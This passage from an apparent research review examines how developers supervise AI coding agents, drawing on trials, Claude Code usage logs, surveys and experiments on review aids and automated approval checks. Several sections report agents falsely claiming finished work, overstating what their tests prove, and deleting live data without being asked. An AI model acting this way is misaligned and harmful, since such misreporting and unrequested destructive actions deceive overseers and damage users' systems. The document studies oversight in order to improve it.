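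Nobody in this pilot had a reason to hold tasks back or drop out because of the random assignment. But because it compares two models, it doesn't measure how much faster either is than working by hand. The choice of task also limits the result. A programmer can time a script to see whether it has become faster, but she has no equally simple way to check that the web shop's refunds are right. A better model's advantage could be smaller on jobs where checking takes up more of the time.

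### Knowing the code well enough to check it

A programmer who delegates a task also misses what she would have learned by doing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether this leaves people less able to understand the result. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

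The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most useful for finding an agent's mistakes. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned.

AI saved only about two minutes on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial may understate the time saved, because everyone had to stop after 35 minutes. Four of the 26 programmers without AI hadn't finished the second task by then, while everyone with AI had.

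Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
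| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the last row delegated the writing just as fully as those in the first row, but they spent a few more minutes asking about the code and did far better on the quiz. With groups this small, the pattern is only weak evidence. People also chose their own way of working, so those who kept asking the assistant to debug may have understood Trio least to begin with.

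Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic's commercial interest is less of a concern here than in the permission-prompt trial, because this trial's result is awkward for a company that sells coding agents.

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning even more than chat assistants do, because agent users have less to think about while writing requests. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited their files. Others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

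The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a certain line changed. In a final task, all the students had to extend their pages with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did only slightly better, even though they had started from more complete pages.

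Balepur and colleagues argue that poor understanding held the agent users back. Among students whose first pages were equally good, the agent users did worse on the extension. That comparison is questionable because a student who earned a score largely by hand was probably a stronger programmer than one who earned the same score with the agent's help. The researchers adjusted for scores on a 12-question test of background knowledge, but a test that short can't capture all of the difference.

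The trial also recorded how students handled the agent's edits. They accepted every change with a single click about half the time, and accepted changes file by file only 14% of the time. The seven students who went file by file at least once averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who at some point let changes through by sending the next request averaged 62%. The file-by-file group also had more background knowledge, so their reviewing may not explain their higher scores.

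Two students felt no need to review the changes because they could see the page working. That is a reasonable check for a game of tic-tac-toe. In the web shop, a quick look would reveal a broken checkout page, but it would miss a fault in the refund screen that appears only when someone returns a single item.

Neither trial measured whether people with weaker understanding miss more faults. If they do, delegated jobs could take substantially longer. When the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the programmer catches 80% of its failures, the web shop's job takes 78 minutes on average. If she caught only 60% because she no longer knew the payment code well, the average would rise to 97 minutes.

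The participants had little reason to study the code. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, and the students didn't know they would be asked about their code. Someone who expects to maintain a program for years might read it more carefully. She could also reread the code or ask an agent to explain it, which the quiz rules did not allow. But both trials lasted a couple of hours at most, and a programmer who delegates every payment job for a year could lose much more of her knowledge than the trials detected.

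### How the results compare with laboratory research

The permission-prompt trial is the closest counterpart to the experiments in which automation failed only once. In both, people mostly missed a rare dangerous event after a long run of harmless ones, and they did worse when it came late. The testers in the trial missed it far more often than people searching cluttered pictures missed rare tools, but the people searching pictures knew what they were looking for, and nobody had told the testers to look for anything.

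The trials on understanding support Bainbridge's argument that operators who stop doing the work lose the knowledge they need to supervise the machine. They also match the pattern Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found across 18 experiments, since Balepur and colleagues' students produced better pages with the agent but knew less about them.

Whether programmers check less when an agent is more reliable remains largely untested. None of these trials gave people agents that differed only in their failure rate and then counted the faults they caught. METR's programmers read nearly everything when the AI was often wrong, which is the right choice under the cost formula, but nobody has repeated the measurement with the same people and a better model. The trials also haven't tested whether programmers, like people in laboratory studies, are less watchful when reliability is steady than when it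 changes, whether their trust recovers slowly after a failure, or whether predictable failures are easier to cope with than random ones. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed automation bias, fatigue and calibration among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future controlled and field studies.

METR's pilot suggests a way to run the missing experiment. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to a more or less reliable agent, let them work with it for several weeks, and then plant the same fault in everyone's code. If users of the less reliable agent caught the fault 80% of the time and users of the more reliable one 60%, researchers would need about 80 programmers in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. METR's first two trials and the two trials on understanding each had between 16 and 57 participants in total.

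## Usage records and surveys of developers who use agents

Trials with programmers usually last a few hours, while companies that sell coding agents can follow millions of sessions over many months as people work on their own projects. The companies' logs record when a user approved an action or stopped the agent, but not how closely the user was paying attention. Researchers can ask users about their attention in surveys, though people may misremember what they did or make it sound better than it was.

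### More autonomy and more interruptions

The most detailed published logs come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by experience. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

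More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have trusted the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

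### Better supervision or less checking?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run and interrupting it when it goes wrong. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can redirect the agent at the next prompt. The agent also helps with supervision by stopping to ask questions, which it does more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks.

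Records from the company's own staff give this view some support. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and the intervention average covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks.

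The same logs are also consistent with users checking less, as we would expect from laboratory research on reliable automation. Even experienced users left 91% of turns uninterrupted, and they may not have been watching some of them. Many interruptions had little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

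The change in approval settings probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether approval was automatic, and all sessions had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of sessions with automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others. Such a large gap is possible, but experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, another explanation Anthropic mentions.

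The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been unusually willing to let the agent run from their first week.

An interruption rate doesn't show whether users stop the agent at the right moments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns go wrong and two users each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9%. A watchful user might make 60 of those interruptions during faulty turns, while someone who interrupts without noticing faults would make about nine of them there by chance.

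To separate the two explanations, researchers would need independent reviews of a random sample of turns, including those that nobody interrupted. They would also need to follow the same users over time and record what those users do after the agent stops, such as opening the changed files or trying the program. If users caught a growing share of the faults as they gained experience, their supervision would have improved even though they approved fewer steps. Randomly assigning the approval setting would show how much of the difference comes from the setting and how much from the people who choose it.

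Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. In agents that other companies build on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

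### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent proposes. The company suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate isn't enough to show that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who read every request and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A plan to rewrite the web shop's refund screen may be safe but not what the programmer wants, whereas she would rarely object to a command that lists files. The trial in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command is much better evidence of inattention.

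Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue" and describes two ways to avoid them: running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools but takes effort to configure, and turning off all the prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. Willison agrees that the fatigue is real but worries more about attackers who hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

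By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every use of an interpreter such as Python. That is almost as broad, because an agent that has to ask before deleting a file could write a Python program that deletes it and run that without asking.

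At some point, 62% of users had turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 97% approval rate leaves out every action that ran without a prompt, so users looked at a smaller share of the agent's actions than that rate might suggest.

A standing permission also stays in effect after the reason for it is gone. In her first week, the web shop's programmer might allow all Python programs because she is tired of approving test runs. Months later, the agent could run one that deletes customer records, and she would see no prompt.

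Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious each harmful action was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Harmful actions therefore do get past users, but we can't tell how often from these figures because they cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own approval mode, so the difference between the two rates may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each mode.

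Automatic approval is now a weaker sign that a user trusts the agent. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in automatic mode unless the user had already chosen another default, so some users may be in that mode only because they never opened the settings.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they check their agents' work. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant.

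The 61% counts developers who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share was lower, between 21% and 36%. Developers were most careful about letting the agent read passwords and other secrets, and least careful about internet access and connected tools.

If these habits were independent, at least 81% of developers would have had one or more of them, but only 64% did. Developers who let one kind of action through therefore tend to let others through too. Those who inspected the list of changed lines were less likely to let through four risky types of action, including destructive commands.

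How much autonomy an agent got also depended heavily on the developer. Developers rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. For testing, 53% of developers chose a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning.

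This may not be poorly calibrated trust, although it looks like it, because the remaining 70% of the variation includes differences in how each person treats different tasks. One developer may have good reasons to give the agent freedom with tests, and another with documentation, and the two activities would still have the same average.

Developers may also say they are stricter with agents than they are in practice. Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, surveyed 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI where they were responsible for the outcome. In daily work, habit and convenience may matter more than responsibility, and many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project.

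Developers who knew about the risks of agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many requests they approved. Careless approval could have led to some of the incidents. The group that knew of none had only 46 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

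Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. This is some evidence against the view that people who let agents run have only switched to another form of supervision. They could still be checking the agent's output more closely, a question Wu and colleagues leave for future research.

The survey also suggests why developers might not check everything:

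- 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write.
- 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.
- 41% often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.
- 50% sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The last of these is reliance without much trust.

When the researchers asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability and 59% mentioned something that would help when an agent fails, such as limits on what it may do, a clear record of its actions or a way to undo them.

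The sample does not represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States. All respondents were using agents at the time, so the survey excludes developers who had given up on them, perhaps after a bad failure.

The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They excluded 251 because people had finished too quickly, and others because they were duplicates, failed attention checks or seemed to come from bots. These exclusions probably removed some honest answers and missed some false ones. The main results were in the same direction for both groups of recruits, which makes it less likely that one bad source of recruits produced them.

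Approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, since a developer may have seen the same test command 200 times. The survey measured how often people approve actions without looking closely, but it didn't cover the standing rules that let many users skip the approval prompts.

### Stated trust since 2023

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey of them. According to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

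In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 66% had been frustrated by answers that were almost right. The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025.

The 2026 survey seems at first to show a spectacular recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts the share with some level of trust at more than 87%, up from 31% a year earlier. But the 2025 results give 33%, and the two surveys asked different questions. In 2025, people chose a point on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026, they chose the statement that best described when they trust AI output:

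| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose the first answer in 2026 without changing her mind. The question about favourable views stayed similar, and those views rose only from 60% to 62%. The 2026 answers still show that trust is mostly conditional, but not how many of the 48% actually verify the output.

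Use of agents grew much faster than any measure of trust. In the 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used agents at work, and in a smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people in April 2026, 59% did. Worry hardly changed between the two surveys. In 2025, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of the April respondents worried about accuracy and security.

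Developers also say they use AI mostly where they can judge the result. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, while 20% used it to release, run or repair live systems.

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, a combined 56% either already let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Agents can't have become that much less reliable in a month, so differences in who answered may account for much of the fall.

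These trends are rough. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide, and that the question about use changed in 2025. Stack Overflow also changed the answer options for trust that year. Different people answer each time, so the fall in trust could mean existing users became disillusioned or more sceptics answered the survey.

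### Asking the same engineers twice, and watching them work

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Most said they spent less time on nearly every task, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work shifted modestly from creating code toward verifying it.

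Developers can spend a larger share of their time on verification while doing less of it. If an engineer's writing time falls from 20 hours a week to ten and her reviewing time falls from five hours to four, reviewing grows from 20% of her time to 29%. Vella and Blincoe think some of the saved time goes into directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it, which they call supervisory engineering work. They collected people's impressions rather than recorded hours, and their study ended before most developers used agents.

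The engineers felt more productive throughout, but their concentration and mental load got worse. In 2026, Wu and colleagues similarly found that agents reduced the workload of 83% of users, yet 63% found at least half of the supervision activities very or extremely demanding. People may therefore check less well because they are tired, even if they still think checking matters.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched them write security-sensitive code with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None put security requirements in the first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. They thought about security mainly when they reviewed the code, when they had to weigh it against deadlines.

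The web shop's programmer could make the same omission. She may know that partial refunds are easy to get wrong and still type only "keep checkout and refunds working as they do now". If she also forgets partial refunds when she reviews the code, her knowledge won't help her catch a mistake in them.

The engineers trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, so their trust had poor functional specificity in Lee and See's terms. Bappy and colleagues also found that years of experience did not reliably predict who would do well. Some engineers had developed their own methods, such as restricting the agent's permissions or asking it at the end whether any security concerns remained. The study covered only 15 people, with one short session each, so it can't establish how common these methods are.

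Two other studies that Wu and colleagues cite give different impressions of how much developers check. Huang and colleagues found that experienced developers plan with their agents and supervise them closely to protect quality. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. The same developer might do both, planning a job carefully and then accepting the result because the tests pass.

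These findings may not apply to scientists who write code for their own research. Vella and Blincoe recruited only professional software engineers, and Bappy and colleagues excluded university employees. A scientist often has no colleague to review her code and no customer to complain about it. She also may not know what the right answer looks like, so a faulty analysis that gives a believable number could go unnoticed for years.

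### What people say and what the logs show

People seem to know that they click through permission prompts, since surveys and logs match quite well on this point. Nearly two-thirds of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they often approved some type of action without close review, and users in Anthropic's logs approved almost everything.

Developers stepped in for similar reasons in the survey and in Anthropic's logs. In the survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. In Anthropic's logs, developers most often interrupted to supply context or a correction. Developers seem to watch mainly for signs that the agent is doing the wrong task, which makes them less likely to notice a dangerous step when the work otherwise looks on track.

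The survey and the logs are harder to compare on how closely people watch. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, while the logs show interruptions in fewer than one turn in ten. Both can be accurate if agents usually go in the right direction. When a programmer doesn't interrupt for 40 minutes, the logs don't show whether they were watching or away from the computer.

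The comparison between survey answers and usage records is weakest for finished code, which matters most to the web shop's customers. About half of the surveyed developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code, but Anthropic's published figures don't cover what users read after the agent stops. The best check on such claims is a trial by Balepur and colleagues, in which students often accepted all of an agent's changes with a single click. But the students were building a game, and professionals may be more careful with code they have to maintain.

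Neither the logs nor the surveys show whether unchecked work was wrong. In the web shop's job, the agent put the wrong amount in the refund code. The log would contain one instruction, no interruptions and a completed turn. In a survey, the programmer might truthfully say that she trusts the agent when she can verify its work, and that all the tests passed. Both records would be the same if the amount had been right.

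To find out whether users are right to skip checks, someone would have to examine a random sample of the changes they accepted without reading. In the web shop, skipping the check saves time overall if fewer than 6.5% of jobs are faulty. Users would therefore have saved time if an audit found faults in 2% of unread changes of that kind, but lost time without knowing it if the audit found faults in 15%.

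## Experiments on ways to make checking more effective

Telling people to be careful is the easiest remedy for poor checking, but apparently a weak one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. People seem to learn more from seeing the automation fail.

### Experience of failure

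In the 2008 experiment with a simulated process plant, described earlier, some participants saw rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training. This made them significantly less complacent, though such training may not eliminate complacency.

Experiencing one kind of failure in training may not make people better at catching other kinds. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later overlooked fewer faults that raised no alarm, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a programmer whose tests once missed a fault might check the code more carefully the next time they all pass, but still believe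 an agent's wrong explanation of how a payment library works.

Doing a task by hand for a while can also help people catch automation failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew three half-hour sessions in a simulator while an automated system managed the engine gauges. Participants caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then managed the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly did. Both groups caught significantly more failures once the automation was back on. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

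The web shop's programmer could do the equivalent by occasionally doing a payment job herself. With the earlier numbers and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a manual job takes 42 minutes longer than a delegated one. Doing every tenth job by hand saves time overall if it raises the share of failures she catches in the other nine from 80% to about 85%. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the manual job would take more time than it saved even if she then caught every failure, though it might still help her keep up her knowledge of the code.

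A team could provide the same experience with fewer resources by planting a known fault in some of the agent's changes and telling the programmer afterwards whether she caught it. The team could also use the results to estimate her detection rate, which is an input to the cost formula and which she can't observe herself. The planted faults would have to resemble the agent's real ones, since experience with one kind of failure may not carry over to another.

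### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to stop people from accepting an AI's answer without thinking. In the online experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

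Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
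| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

People who had to think first caught many more of the AI's mistakes, but their overall results hardly improved. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals the AI got right. They apparently became more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones. On meals the AI got wrong, they were still right far less often than people who worked without it.

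Participants found the three designs more complex, though they didn't trust or like them significantly less. Participants who liked and trusted the system more caught fewer of its mistakes. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer could therefore pick one that makes them miss more mistakes.

The added time also depends on where the designer puts the pause. A 30-second wait before each of 50 permission prompts would add 25 minutes to the web shop's job, as long as it takes to check all the finished code. If the user instead wrote down the correct refund for a returned spatula before opening the agent's report, that would take a minute or two. The experiment involved meals rather than code, but the second method takes so little time that it would be worthwhile even if it caught only an occasional fault.

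### Reducing the effort of a check

Explanations often fail to stop people from following a wrong answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that this happens because checking an explanation is often as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

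The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

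People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the view that people miss some faults because they judge that checking isn't worth the effort.

The explanations in these studies always exposed the AI's mistakes, but a coding agent's report often doesn't. A clear explanation of how refunds work could make a faulty program more convincing. A list of every type of refund, with the amount the program actually pays out, would be a better counterpart to the highlighted route.

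In Lijo's model of checking, faster checking saves time and lets fewer faults through. Suppose a tool lets the web shop's programmer find faults twice as fast. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the best amount of time for her to spend checking falls from 28 minutes to about 20, and the share of jobs with an undetected fault falls from 3.2% to 1.6%. A more reliable agent would mostly save her time rather than reduce undetected faults.

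Live programming shows the values in a program beside the code, so a programmer can see what a line does without writing a test. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi and colleagues studied it as an aid for checking AI-written code. Yang and colleagues mention one participant in that study who relied on a code comment that didn't match what the code did. In the web shop, a programmer who expects €12 could see €90 in a live display, but only if she tries a partial refund and looks at the number.

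Looking at results may not be enough for people who don't know what the right answer is. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites one study in which inspecting data by eye worked as a check and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. The paper also analyses 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI to write code. About 53% described running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported.

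### Marking doubtful code

A tool that marked the lines most likely to be wrong could shorten the check much further. If it marked a tenth of the changed lines in the web shop, and these contained 60% of the faults, reading only those lines would take about two and a half minutes and catch 48% of failures. With an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the job would then take 31 minutes on average, compared with 46 minutes for a full check and 40 for no check.

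Good marks are hard to produce. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and a tool can highlight the least probable parts. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which such highlighting did not change programmers' behaviour. One likely reason is that these probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is, so the tool could highlight an unusual but harmless variable name and miss a common mistake. In the web shop, the fault is an amount that the agent left out, so there is no wrong word to highlight.

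Buçinca and colleagues also tried showing the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain, but this worked no better than an explanation alone. A coding agent's stated confidence can also be barely better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

Labels that only mark code as AI-written give reviewers even less guidance. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reviewing human-written code with planted faults. Some reviewers saw certain passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same passages unlabelled. The label led reviewers to spend more time but not to scrutinise the code more closely. Someone who has delegated a whole job would learn nothing from such a label, because it would apply to every changed line.

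### What passing tests prove

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result in the case tested, under the conditions of the test. In 56 of the 339 challenged claims that Yang and colleagues analysed, the agent had treated a real edit or a partial check as proof of more than it showed. One agent tested a rebuilt plug-in with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it with the real program.

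Tests may be even less informative when the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests. Suppose the web shop's agent writes its code as if the new payment library refunded only the returned item by default, which it doesn't. If the agent then tests partial refunds on a stand-in payment service that it built with the same mistake, the test will pass. We don't know how often this happens, but the programmer can guard against it by specifying the €12 refund herself and running the test on the payment company's own test system.

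Software can also check the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

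For the web shop, such a detector might flag that no test supports the claim about partial refunds. The programmer would then know where to look, but she would still have to check whether the refunds were right.

### A second model as reviewer

Early language models were poor judges of code. Cihan (2025) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* that GPT-4o correctly judged whether AI-written code was right only 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 64%. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers assessed AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code and complained that some reviews were irrelevant, too long or incorrect.

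Newer models can be much better reviewers, but it matters whose work they review. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and then a reviewer read it and returned a final version without running the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

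| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it corrected 26 of the 33 faulty ones and broke five of the 83 sound ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it corrected three of the ten faulty ones and broke 13 of the 106 sound ones. The better the model that writes the solutions, the fewer faulty ones a reviewer has to correct and the more sound ones it can break. If Claude always corrected and broke solutions at the rates it did for GPT-5.5, its review would break more solutions than it corrected for any model that was already right more than about 93% of the time.

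Having the stronger coding model write the code can also work better than having it review another model's code. Claude alone passed slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, and cost about half as much (23 cents per problem instead of 44).

The damage to sound code is consistent with *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. A reviewer that only lists possible problems can't break the code, but the programmer then has to decide which problems are real. Reviewers that can run tests might also do better than those in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

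A different model might find faults that the first one missed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model family may miss the same problems when it reviews code as when it writes it, and recommends several independent reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this idea on 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

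However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better at reviewing than the original writer. The evidence is also weak because Song had to discard one set of reviews of uncertain origin and could not verify the other same-model records. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

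### Automated approval of actions

Anthropic has gone further with permission prompts and replaced the user's review with an automated check. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It can also use facts that a busy person might not look up, such as whether there is any unsaved work before running a command that could discard it. In one case at Anthropic, it stopped an agent from shutting down so many processes that training jobs on hundreds of processors would have ended.

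In the trial with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 (5%) that the check let through. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the check missed were apparently also the hardest for people to recognise.

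It is much harder to tell whether the automated check reduces harm in real work. In the flagged sessions described earlier, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check. The rates differed at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose 24 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm, whether approval is manual or automated, and the system flags all of the harmful ones. If it flags 381 of 10,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of 10,000 automated ones in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm is equally common in both. If the system instead flags more harmless sessions with manual approval, the true difference could be larger than the published one.

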